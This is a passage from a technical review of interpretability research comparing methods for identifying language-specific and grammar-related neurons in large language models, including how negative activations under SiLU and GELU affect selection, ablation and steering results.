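A simple repair is to measure how far an activation is from zero and ignore its sign. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did this to decide which neurons they could delete from models specialised in mathematics or programming. They took the absolute value of each gated product, averaged it over the tokens of a prompt, and compared prompts for the model's own task with "distractor" prompts, which were ordinary conversations and questions about a passage:

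$$S = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{distractor}}}{\sigma}$$

Here the two $\mu$ terms are a neuron's averages over the target and distractor prompts, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over all of them.

Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. A neuron whose gated product alternates between 2 and −2 has a signed average of zero, as if it did nothing, but an absolute average of 2. The absolute average also suits the gated product better than the gate activation, where positive values would usually dominate it.

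Absolute values recover neurons whose values are all positive or all negative, but only if those values are further from zero on the target. If they are closer to zero, $S$ is negative and the neuron becomes a candidate for deletion. The score also misses some neurons that counting positive activations would easily find. A neuron at 0.5 in French and −0.5 in every other language has an absolute average of 0.5 in all of them, so $S$ is zero. Its activation rates at the same site would be 1 in French and 0 in the others, the clearest result LAPE can give.

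In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%. Deleting 20% reduced it to 85.7%, and deleting 35% reduced it to 57.9%. Accuracy understates the damage because the model sometimes gave the right answer and then failed to stop. At 20% deletion, 27.5% of its outputs became repetitive or never ended.

Siam and colleagues found that random deletion did more harm than selective deletion in all four of their models and at every level they tried. Deleting about 10% of neurons from the other end of the ranking made performance collapse. The score clearly contains information about which neurons a task needs, but a comparison with random deletion can't show that ignoring the sign improved the score. Testing that would require applying a signed score or a count to the same models.

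### Average precision from both ends

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, avoided a threshold by asking how well a neuron's value separates texts in one language from texts in others. Their procedure was:

1. Run 500 texts in each of six languages through the model.
2. For each text, average the neuron's value over all tokens.
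3. Rank the 3,000 texts from the highest average to the lowest.
4. Go down the ranking and, at each text in the target language, note what share of the texts so far are in that language. The mean of these shares is the neuron's average precision.
5. Select the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest.

If all 500 French texts come first, the average precision is 1. A random order gives about 0.17, and putting the French texts last gives about 0.09. Average precision depends only on the order, so the position of zero has no effect. A neuron with any of the four patterns can qualify, at the top if its values are higher in French and at the bottom if they are lower.

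Kojima and colleagues added the selection of the lowest 1,000 neurons when they adapted the method from Cuadros and colleagues, who took the maximum over tokens instead of the average and kept only the highest-scoring neurons. Both choices bias the method against negative values even without a threshold. One positive activation makes a text's maximum positive, and a neuron that is reliably low in French never reaches the top of the ranking.

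To test the neurons, Kojima and colleagues fixed each one at its median value for the target language and had the model generate 100 texts with no prompt. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages. XGLM, like BLOOM, is a multilingual model.

| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
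| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

In BLOOM, the bottom neurons worked slightly better than the top ones on average, but the balance varied greatly by language. For Chinese, the top neurons produced the right language 1% of the time and the bottom neurons 89%. For German, the figures were 60% and 0%. A method that kept only the top neurons would have failed almost completely on Chinese.

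Changing both the top and bottom groups worked best on average in every model, but it also meant changing 2,000 neurons instead of 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the larger number of neurons, because in a separate test on Spanish in XGLM, changing more neurons generally raised the success rate, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. This doesn't affect the comparison between the top and bottom groups, which are the same size.

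A low average precision means that the neuron's values are lower in the target language, but not necessarily negative. Kojima and colleagues plotted the values and found that the bottom neurons tended to be negative in the target language. But they used the word "neuron" more broadly than most of this research. They counted 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while Tang and colleagues counted about 352,000. The larger number matches the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers.

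Many of those values come straight from a matrix multiplication, so they can be negative whatever nonlinearity the model uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence for selecting neurons from both ends of a ranking, and only indirect evidence about the negative outputs of SiLU or GELU. Yamamoto and colleagues and the distribution-aware paper both group this method with methods that count positive activations, but their criticism of the zero threshold doesn't apply to it.

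Average precision compresses the differences between rankings that are worse than chance, since a random ranking scores only 0.08 higher than a perfectly reversed one. Moving ten French texts to the top of a reversed ranking raises the score from 0.09 to 0.11, a quarter of that range. The probability that a randomly chosen French text ranks above a randomly chosen text in another language would treat both ends of the scale equally, since it runs from 0 to 1 with chance at 0.5. Averaging over tokens also hides neurons that respond strongly to a few words, which is a particular problem when identifying culture neurons.

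### The 90th-percentile rule

Mondal and colleagues kept LAPE's idea of an activation rate but replaced its threshold of zero with the 90th percentile of the activations. The result depends on which activations are used to compute the percentile. They describe it as the percentile of the overall distribution, but their formula computes a separate percentile for each neuron in each language.

Taken literally, the formula gives every neuron the same score, because one tenth of any set of values lies above its own 90th percentile, apart from ties and rounding. A neuron's rate is therefore 0.1 in every language, however much its activations differ between languages. With four languages the entropy is always ln 4, so the scores can't be used to rank neurons.

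The plots show the same number of selected neurons for every language, which could result from either identical scores or a fixed quota per language. The selected neurons also overlap little with LAPE's, but so would an arbitrary selection, so the small overlap is not evidence that the rule recovered neurons LAPE had missed.

This also affects how to read the paper's main finding, that intervening on language-specific neurons improved accuracy in low-resource languages by less than one percentage point. The result is evidence about the neurons that LAPE selects. But the percentile rule may not have selected neurons with important negative values, so its results may provide little evidence about whether such neurons can help.

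One way to get a usable score is to pool each neuron's activations from all languages and use a single percentile of them as its threshold. With equal amounts of text in four languages, a neuron whose values are clearly highest in French has rates of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and an entropy of zero, even if all its values are negative. But if its values are clearly lowest in French, the rates are 0 for French and 0.133 for each of the others. The entropy is then 1.10, which makes the neuron about as hard to find as it was under LAPE.

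The other option is to take one percentile over all neurons together, which is the more natural reading of "overall". This would discard more than the zero threshold does. Only about a quarter of gate activations in Llama 3.1 8B are positive, so the 90th percentile of all gate activations is above zero. Every negative value and more than half of the positive ones would count as inactive.

None of these versions measures the negative tail. To measure it, a method would also have to count values below a low percentile, such as the neuron's own 10th percentile over all languages. The neuron that is lowest in French would then have a rate of 0.4 in French and 0 in the other three languages, giving it an entropy of zero.

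SiLU's dip below zero complicates even this two-sided version. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations are around −6 in French and −1.3 elsewhere. The activations are then about −0.01 and −0.28, so French has the lowest pre-activations but the highest activations. Percentiles or rankings computed on pre-activations would keep the original order and describe what the neuron responds to, while those computed on activations describe what it outputs.

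## Finding language neurons from the whole activation distribution

The distribution-aware paper introduced Distribution-aware Language Neuron selection (DLN) in September 2026. DLN compares whole distributions of activations, so it doesn't need to define "active". It selects a neuron if its gate activations in one language, or in a small group of languages, are clearly separate from those in the others, regardless of where zero falls.

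### The selection procedure

1. Run text in each language through the model and record each neuron's gate activation $a$.
2. For each neuron, build one histogram per language, using the same 400 bins for all of them.
3. For each pair of languages $k$ and $k'$, compute the overlap coefficient:

$$\text{overlap}(k, k') = \sum_b \min\big(p_k(b),\, p_{k'}(b)\big)$$

4. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
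5. Keep the neuron if this largest overlap is below a threshold. A percentile sets the threshold, and at the paper's main setting of 1% it was 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B.
6. Assign the neuron to the languages in the smaller group.

In the formula, $p_k(b)$ is the share of language $k$'s activations that fall in bin $b$. The overlap is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no bin in common.

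Suppose a neuron's French histogram overlaps with its English, Chinese and Vietnamese histograms by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and those three overlap with each other by at least 0.80. If we separate French from the rest, the largest overlap between the two groups is 0.20. Every other split puts at least two of the other three languages on opposite sides, so its largest overlap is at least 0.80. The best split therefore isolates French, and the neuron passes.

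A neuron is single-language if its smaller group contains one language, and multi-language if that group contains two or three. In Llama 3.1 8B, DLN selected 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons out of 458,752. Splitting the languages into only two groups lost little, because just 50 of the selected neurons had a second split that passed the threshold.

The threshold is strict, since two bell curves of equal width overlap by less than 0.40 only if their centres are more than about 1.7 standard deviations apart. DLN can select neurons with any of the four activation patterns described earlier, including those with negative activations in every language, but it excludes neurons whose values differ only slightly between languages.

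*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes a related approach, linking a concept to a range of activations around the neuron's average for that concept, with a width based on the standard deviation. This works best when the activations are roughly bell-shaped, whereas DLN's histograms can have any shape.

### Results under mean ablation

The researchers tested DLN mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a smaller open model. They used the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues and compared DLN with LAPE and with the language-specific neurons selected using Zhang and colleagues' score.

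For each language, they replaced the selected neurons' gate activations with their averages over the other six languages. They then measured how much the negative log-likelihood rose on new Wikipedia text and on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. If the neurons are well chosen, it rises a lot for the language they were selected for and little for the others.

On Wikipedia text in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating DLN's single-language neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of their own language by 1.20 on average, which more than triples perplexity. It raised the negative log-likelihood of other languages by only 0.006. Ablating LAPE's neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of their own language by 0.57, although there were 4,587 of them.

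The paper's headline figure is that DLN does up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as LAPE. For Wikipedia text alone, dividing the average damage by the total number of neurons gives a ratio that depends heavily on the model. It is 1.3 for Qwen3-4B, 3.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.2 for SmolLM3, and nearly 7 for Aya-23-8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

Ablation also reduced accuracy on two multilingual tests. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about a passage, and MGSM has school mathematics problems in five of the seven languages. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for the language whose neurons the researchers ablated.

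| Model | Test | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Belebele | 2.75 | 1.22 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MGSM | 6.96 | 4.40 | 9.44 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Belebele | 2.46 | 1.25 | 5.56 |
| SmolLM3 3B | MGSM | 3.60 | 0.72 | 7.76 |

In the other languages, accuracy fell by less than one point on average for every method. The Belebele drops look small partly because the models were not good at the test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47%, and guessing would score 25%, so a loss of 4.94 points is more than a fifth of its margin over guessing.

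Chinese was the exception, with only 27 single-language neurons found by DLN in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating them lowered the Belebele score by 0.11 points, compared with 3.33 for LAPE's 715 Chinese neurons. Most of DLN's Chinese neurons were in a group shared with Japanese. Ablating that group raised the negative log-likelihood of Chinese by 1.24, so these neurons do matter for Chinese, but the averages above leave them out because they are not specific to one language.

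The groups also differ between models. In Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3, the most common group containing English was English, French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B, it was English and Chinese, probably because Qwen's training data contained much more Chinese.

### English neurons

LAPE identified 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the same number Gurgurov and colleagues found in their run with 21 languages. Ablating LAPE's neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of English by only 0.004, while ablating DLN's 188 English neurons raised it by 1.47. English MGSM scores fell by 0.4 percentage points with LAPE's neurons ablated and by 12 with DLN's. LAPE did somewhat better in Llama 3.1 70B, where ablating its English neurons raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.23, compared with 1.49 for DLN's.

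*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) repeats the hypothesis that the count of English neurons is low because English is the default language. Most of the English neurons that DLN finds have lower activations on English text than on text in other languages, so they could equally be called "non-English neurons". This suggests that the model may write English by default when these activations are low.

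Mean ablation raises these neurons to their usual activation on other languages while the model processes English. Zero ablation barely changes their activations, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised the negative log-likelihood of English by only 0.011.

The researchers conclude that these neurons encode English partly through negative values, which zero ablation doesn't disrupt enough. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model doesn't need the small negative outputs but is disrupted when neurons associated with other languages switch on. Applying the two ablations to a ReLU neuron that was at 0 on English text and 0.7 elsewhere would produce the same pattern of results.

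Some earlier results are consistent with this. When Kojima and colleagues steered the smallest XGLM model, English was the only one of six languages where the neurons with the lowest average precision worked better than those with the highest (77% against 62%). In BLOOM, however, the neurons with the highest average precision worked better for English (78% against 67%).

Gurgurov and colleagues had trouble using LAPE's neurons to stop Llama 3.1 8B from answering in English. Setting the neurons to zero did not have the effect they wanted, so they used −1, and had to use −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, both far below SiLU's minimum. Even then, suppressing the English neurons made Llama switch to Spanish, French or Russian in only a few cases.

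How a method scores importance also affects which languages appear to have their own neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much each neuron affects the model's error. This reliably located neurons for Chinese but not for English, and a different attribution score reversed the result. DLN finds a clear set for English and hardly any for Chinese alone.

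### Steering into and out of English

The researchers next tested whether English neurons could switch the language of Llama 3.1 8B's output. They divided DLN's English neurons by whether their average activation on English text was positive or negative. To switch from one language to another, they set the first language's neurons to their average activation on other languages, and the second language's neurons to their average activation on the second language.

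They used 400 text samples per language and counted an output as a success when an automatic classifier identified it as the intended language. They tested the 68 positive neurons and, to keep the groups equal in size, the 68 highest-ranked negative ones.

| Switch | LAPE's English neurons | DLN, positive | DLN, all negative | DLN, top 68 negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English to another language | 1% | 15% | 75% | 76% |
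| From another language to English | 97% | 96% | 71% | 43% |

The positive neurons' 15% success rate comes entirely from Chinese and Japanese, where they succeeded 39% and 49% of the time. They never worked for French, Spanish, Vietnamese or Indonesian. The negative neurons succeeded at least 57% of the time for every language, and 90% of the time for French.

The researchers describe the positive neurons as producing English and the negative neurons as a separate circuit for switching away from it. The table is good evidence that the two groups have different effects, and the equal-sized comparison rules out the number of neurons as the reason. But "negative" refers only to a neuron's average activation on English text. The intervention for switching out of English sets the negative neurons to their average activation over other languages, which is probably positive for most of them.

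In both directions, then, the neurons that work best are mostly those whose activation the intervention increases. These are the positive neurons when going into English, and the neurons that normally have low activation on English text when going out of it. So the 75% success rate is strong evidence that LAPE misses useful neurons, but weak evidence that the model uses information in their negative outputs.

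Steering into English is also the easier test, because models often fall back on English anyway. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found steering toward English easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language it tested. For Chinese in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering toward English succeeded without producing broken text in 37% of the region tested, compared with 14% for steering away from English. This asymmetry probably accounts for part of LAPE's 97%.

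A larger comparison in the paper's appendix is less favourable to DLN's single-language neurons. When the researchers tried to switch Llama 3.1 8B from other languages into Chinese, LAPE succeeded 65% of the time and DLN's single-language neurons 14%. Adding the multi-language neurons raised DLN's rate to 76%. Even then, LAPE did better when switching from Vietnamese, Indonesian and French, although the paper says DLN outperformed LAPE in every scenario.

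LAPE doesn't always fail to switch out of English. In Qwen3-4B, it switched from English to Chinese 90% of the time and to Japanese 99% of the time. These appendix tests also treated the first language's neurons differently for each method, setting LAPE's to zero and DLN's to their average over other languages, so the results compare combinations of selection and intervention.

### How the choice of ablation affects the comparison

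Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning as an activation. They mean an average over a whole dataset. The DLN experiments instead excluded the language being tested from the average, so the ablation inserted a value typical of other languages.

This favours DLN, because DLN selects neurons whose activations in one language differ from those in the others, and mean ablation moves each neuron across that gap. LAPE's original tests used zero ablation. The researchers ran both kinds of ablation, and the table gives the average damage on Wikipedia text over seven languages, again for single-language neurons only. The last column compares damage per neuron.

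| Model | Ablation | LAPE | DLN | DLN's damage per neuron relative to LAPE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | zero | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mean | 0.57 | 1.20 | 3.3 times |
| SmolLM3 3B | zero | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| SmolLM3 3B | mean | 0.59 | 1.40 | 4.2 times |
| Qwen3-4B | zero | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3-4B | mean | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.3 times |

With zero ablation, removing the neurons found by either method does about the same total damage, and DLN does it with fewer neurons. So DLN is more efficient under either test, but most of its large lead in Llama and SmolLM3 appears only with mean ablation.

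Zero ablation tests whether the model needs what a neuron normally adds. Mean ablation, which inserts the neuron's average activation from another language, also tests whether the model reacts to a misleading signal. It is still a reasonable test, because zero ablation can't show what happens when a neuron that is normally quiet on English text becomes active.

Other research finds similarly large effects from the choice of replacement value. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons for language tasks in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points when the replacement values came from a contrasting input, 8.5 points when they were zero, and 6.2 points when they were averages over a corpus.

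The distribution-aware paper also tests whether shifting any neurons this far would do the same damage. The researchers chose random neurons that neither method had selected, with the same number in every layer, and shifted each by as many standard deviations as a matching DLN neuron, usually about two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random shifts caused damage of 0.013, about 1% of DLN's 1.20, and harmed the other languages as much as the target. The result was similar in SmolLM3, where the random shifts caused damage of 0.010, compared with 1.40 for DLN.

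This is good evidence that the damage depends on which neurons the researchers move. The control is an imperfect match, though, because standard deviations differ between neurons. DLN's French neurons have a standard deviation of roughly 0.55, so a shift of two standard deviations moves them by about 1.1. A random neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move by only 0.2. The control also includes no LAPE neurons, so it doesn't remove the advantage that the choice of ablation gives DLN over LAPE.

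### Where DLN's advantage comes from

Unlike LAPE, DLN uses negative values, measures how far apart the distributions are, and groups languages instead of computing an entropy. The overall results don't separate the effects of these changes, but the neurons that only one method selects give some indication. Selectivity here means the damage to the target language relative to the damage to other languages, measured on Wikipedia text.

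| Model | Selected by | Neurons | Damage to target | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 989 | 0.265 | 203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DLN only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 75 |
| SmolLM3 3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | both | 749 | 0.331 | 239 |
| SmolLM3 3B | DLN only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 204 |

The neurons that both methods select are the most selective. If LAPE kept only these, its damage per neuron would be two to three times as high, without the addition of any neuron it had missed. A good part of DLN's advantage therefore comes from excluding weak neurons that LAPE includes.

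These figures are rough because the effects aren't additive. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the shared neurons and the DLN-only neurons separately does a total of 0.56 damage, but ablating them together does 1.20.

Negative average activations are common only among DLN's English neurons, which are a small part of the selection. Across all seven languages, about 5–8% of DLN's single-language neurons have a negative average activation in their own language.

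Excluding English changes DLN's advantage over LAPE little. Under mean ablation, DLN's damage per neuron falls from 3.3 to 2.8 times LAPE's in Llama 3.1 8B and stays at 4.2 times in SmolLM3. Most of the overall gain must therefore come from neurons whose average activation is positive in their own language.

A count of positive activations can miss such neurons even when the languages are well separated. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.6 in French and −0.5 in three other languages. Its activation rates are 95% and 31%, so its entropy is 1.24 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. A second neuron's curves are closer together, centred on 0.1 in French and −1.5 elsewhere, but its rates are 54% and 7%, so its entropy is lower, at 0.88 nats.

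LAPE ranks the second neuron higher because the ratio between its rates is larger. DLN ranks the first higher because its French and non-French activations overlap by only 0.29. The second neuron's overlap is at least 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40, so DLN excludes it.

The paper's comparison of distance measures also suggests that clear separation between distributions matters. Several other measures of overlap selected nearly the same neurons as DLN's. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, did worse. With the same number of neurons, its selection caused damage of 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B, about half of DLN's 1.20. It tended to select neurons with widely spread activations, even when the activations for different languages overlapped.

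To test the negative values directly, one could set every negative activation in the recorded data to zero, leave the model unchanged, and run DLN again. Any drop in performance would come from losing the information in the negative values. Neurons that are inactive on English but active on other languages would probably still be selected, because their English activations would cluster at zero while the others stayed above it. Neurons whose activations are negative in every language would no longer be selected.

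## What happens when only the negative values are removed

Setting negative values to zero inside the running model shows whether the model depends on them, which steering with English neurons couldn't show. Kong and colleagues clamped a small set of neurons this way, leaving every positive value unchanged. With 1% of neurons clamped, two of their three main models scored close to chance on a grammar test.

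### Wasserstein neurons

The clamped neurons were Wasserstein neurons, a small group whose pre-activations have an unusually irregular distribution, rather than neurons linked to a language or a subject. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) named them in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* while studying which weights can be removed from a model.

Most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve. To measure how far a neuron departs from one, the researchers rescale its pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compute the Wasserstein distance (WD) to the standard normal distribution:

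$$\text{WD} = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right|\,dq$$

Here $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a share $q$ of the rescaled pre-activations fall below, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. A neuron whose pre-activations are exactly normally distributed scores 0. One that took only two values, equally often, would score about 0.54. In LLaMA-2 7B, Sawmya and colleagues contrast a random neuron that scores 0.050 with a Wasserstein neuron that scores 0.524.

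Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations for similar inputs. Mapping difficulty (MD) measures this by comparing pairs of tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{MD} = \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{|g_i - g_j|\,/\,N_g}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\,/\,N_x}$$

$N_g$ is the median difference between two pre-activations, and $N_x$ is the largest distance between two inputs. If two inputs are $0.1N_x$ apart and their pre-activations differ by $2N_g$, the ratio for that pair is $2/0.1 = 20$.

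The two measures pick out mostly the same neurons. Kong and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons by each measure in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons on both lists made up 67–83% of all the neurons on either list. The overlap between the neurons with the highest WD and those with the most skewed distributions was only 24–53%, so WD doesn't just measure skew.

Sawmya and colleagues had already shown that these neurons matter. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted most of the input weights of the 3% of neurons with the highest WD. This harmed the model more than doing the same to random neurons, or to the neurons with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. The experiment didn't show whether the neurons' negative values contribute to their importance.

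### What the clamp removes

The clamp replaces $g$ with $\max(g, 0)$ just before the nonlinearity. SiLU and GELU both map zero to zero, so every negative activation becomes zero and every positive one stays the same.

Setting negative activations to zero changes each one by its magnitude, which is at most 0.28 under SiLU and 0.17 under GELU. This mostly affects neurons with mildly negative inputs to the activation function, because strongly negative inputs already produce activations close to zero. In a gated layer, the up value multiplies the activation, so the neuron's output can change by more.

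The clamp also removes differences between negative values, since they all become zero. It doesn't change which tokens have activations above zero, so a count of positive activations stays the same. Any damage from the clamp must therefore come from changes that the count doesn't measure.

Kong and colleagues used two controls. In one, they clamped the same number of random neurons in each layer. In the other, they clamped the neurons with the lowest WD, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the Wasserstein neurons.

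### Grammar and other abilities

Clamping the negative values of the 2% of neurons with the highest WD doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Clamping random neurons had far less effect. Matching the effect of clamping the top 1% required clamping the lowest-WD neurons in much larger numbers, roughly 20% of all neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. In Llama, this is about 5,000 neurons per layer, compared with 143 for the top 1%.

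They then tested grammar with two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE (targeted syntactic evaluation), which use pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers a wide range of grammar, while TSE covers subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

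The table gives accuracy in percent. "Other" is the average over eight benchmarks of science questions, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model | Test | No clamp | Top 1% by WD | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
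| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons removed about 85% of the models' margin over guessing on TSE. Both models lost only 4 to 5 points on BLiMP, so they kept most of the grammar it covers. Qwen lost much less on TSE, though still more than with the control.

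On the other benchmarks, Llama and Mistral showed the reverse pattern. Llama lost about 4 points when its Wasserstein neurons were clamped and about 11 with the perplexity-matched control. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that one intervention mainly harms grammar and the other mainly harms everything else. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because clamping its Wasserstein neurons did slightly more harm than the control on the other benchmarks too (2.0 points against 1.7).

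The reversal is less convincing than the grammar result, partly because matching the perplexity made some reversal likely. In Llama, the Wasserstein clamp did most of its extra damage on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. If two interventions do the same total damage and one concentrates it on these words, the other must do more damage elsewhere. The Llama control was also slightly too strong, since the benchmark tests clamped 40% of the neurons when about 35% would have matched.

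Kong and colleagues chose these neurons for their unusual distributions, so the result may not apply to a typical neuron. Clamping a random 1% of neurons changed almost nothing, which suggests that a researcher can usually ignore the negative values of any one neuron. But clamping the 40% of Llama's neurons with the lowest WD cut accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, from 81% to 60%. Negative values in ordinary neurons therefore matter in combination, although each neuron contributes little.

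The random control neurons also aren't matched to the Wasserstein neurons on how much the clamp removes. Wasserstein neurons may have more of their values in the dip, in which case the clamp changes them more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* addressed a similar problem with a displacement-matched control, which moved random neurons by as many standard deviations as the selected ones.

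Clamping might also cause the damage simply by putting the model in states that never occurred in training. Zero is an ordinary value for one neuron, but the model was never trained with 143 neurons per layer that can't go negative. The perplexity-matched control makes this a less likely explanation for the loss of grammar, because it clamps far more neurons and TSE accuracy in Llama and Mistral still rose slightly.

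The tests used only English, and the researchers didn't compare Wasserstein neurons with the neurons that LAPE selects or misses. The clamping results show that models use negative values, but not that those values distinguish one language from another.

### "For" and "the"

Kong and colleagues examined neuron 5176 in the second feed-forward layer of Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model with GELU, to see how a Wasserstein neuron could help with grammar. They formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and ranked the pairs by how far apart the neuron placed the two tokens relative to the distance between their inputs. Most of the top pairs were function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was more negative than the other.

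Suppose the neuron's pre-activation is −0.75 on one word and −3 on the other. GELU turns these into −0.17 and −0.004, so the neuron subtracts a small multiple of its output vector from the residual stream on the first word and leaves the stream almost unchanged on the second. Later layers can use that difference. The neuron counts as inactive on both words if only positive activations are counted, and the clamp sets both activations to zero.

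Other neurons in the same layer made similarly narrow distinctions. Neuron 1168 separated "and" from other tokens, neuron 4093 picked out past-tense verbs, and neuron 5776 separated numbers from everything else.

However, a large gap between two negative pre-activations can nearly disappear after the nonlinearity. For example, the GELU outputs at −3 and −5 are both practically zero. Mapping difficulty is computed from pre-activations, so it can overstate the difference that later layers receive.

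In Pythia 1.4B, both values were negative in at least 30% of the most widely separated pairs in every layer but the first, and the share was highest in the second layer. In Llama, most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, so the clamp narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Llama's grammar still got much worse, so the mechanism in neuron 5176 probably isn't the whole explanation there.

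Kong and colleagues also clamped Llama one layer at a time and found more grammatical errors in layers with more negative-negative pairs. They treat this as only suggestive, because the clamp collapses exactly those pairs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping Wasserstein neurons in the first four of Llama's 32 layers increased errors on words such as "ever" by 20%. On BLiMP, the largest losses were in subject-verb agreement and ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the context supplies.

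The researchers plot a Wasserstein neuron from OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU. Its irregularity lies above zero, while the Pythia neuron's lies below. They write that ReLU models such as OPT "do not exhibit comparable structure in the negative space". So ReLU models can have Wasserstein neurons too, with the irregularity in the positive values, which ReLU passes to later layers. This would be expected if training shapes only the values that affect the output. But OPT and Pythia differ in more than their activation functions, and two plotted neurons can't establish a general rule.

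### Training checkpoints

The developers of Pythia released copies of the models saved at many points during training. Kong and colleagues took the neurons with the highest WD at the end of training and traced them back through these checkpoints. In most of the models, these neurons became irregular within about 25,000 training steps, or 50 billion tokens. Their average WD rose along with the model's accuracy on TSE.

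The researchers then clamped the top 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at each checkpoint. The more irregular the neurons had become, the more grammatical errors the clamp caused. Neither control showed this relationship.

A model has little grammar to lose early in training, so clamping should do more damage later whatever the neurons' distributions look like. The controls show that the model wasn't simply becoming more fragile to clamping of any kind. These results are good evidence that the model comes to rely on these particular neurons as it learns grammar. But WD and grammatical accuracy both rise with training, so the results don't show that the model relies on these neurons because their distributions are irregular.

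### Sign and depth

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues tried three other changes to the activation function of Wasserstein neurons:

- **Straightening the positive side**, by using $g$ in place of SiLU($g$) when $g$ is positive, made very little difference.
- **Setting positive values to zero** did more damage than setting negative values to zero.
- **Reversing the sign of negative activations**, so that −0.27 becomes 0.27, did even more damage when applied to 2% of neurons. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

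Removing the positive values does more damage than removing the negative ones, even in neurons chosen for their irregular distributions. This gives some support to counting only positive activations.

Kong and colleagues conclude from the reversal that the sign of a negative activation matters, not just its size. Reversing the sign keeps every activation the same size, so it largely preserves the scale of the residual stream. But it also moves each activation twice as far as the clamp does. For example, an activation of −0.27 becomes 0.27 instead of 0.

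A rough calculation suggests that distance alone doesn't explain the damage. Clamping 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. If the logarithm of perplexity rose in proportion to the distance, reversing the sign would multiply perplexity by about four, but the actual factor was 350. This is not conclusive, because damage can grow much faster than the size of a change, especially once a model is far from its normal states.

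For neuron identification, the more useful question is whether depth matters, because a count already records the sign. Reversing the sign doesn't test that.

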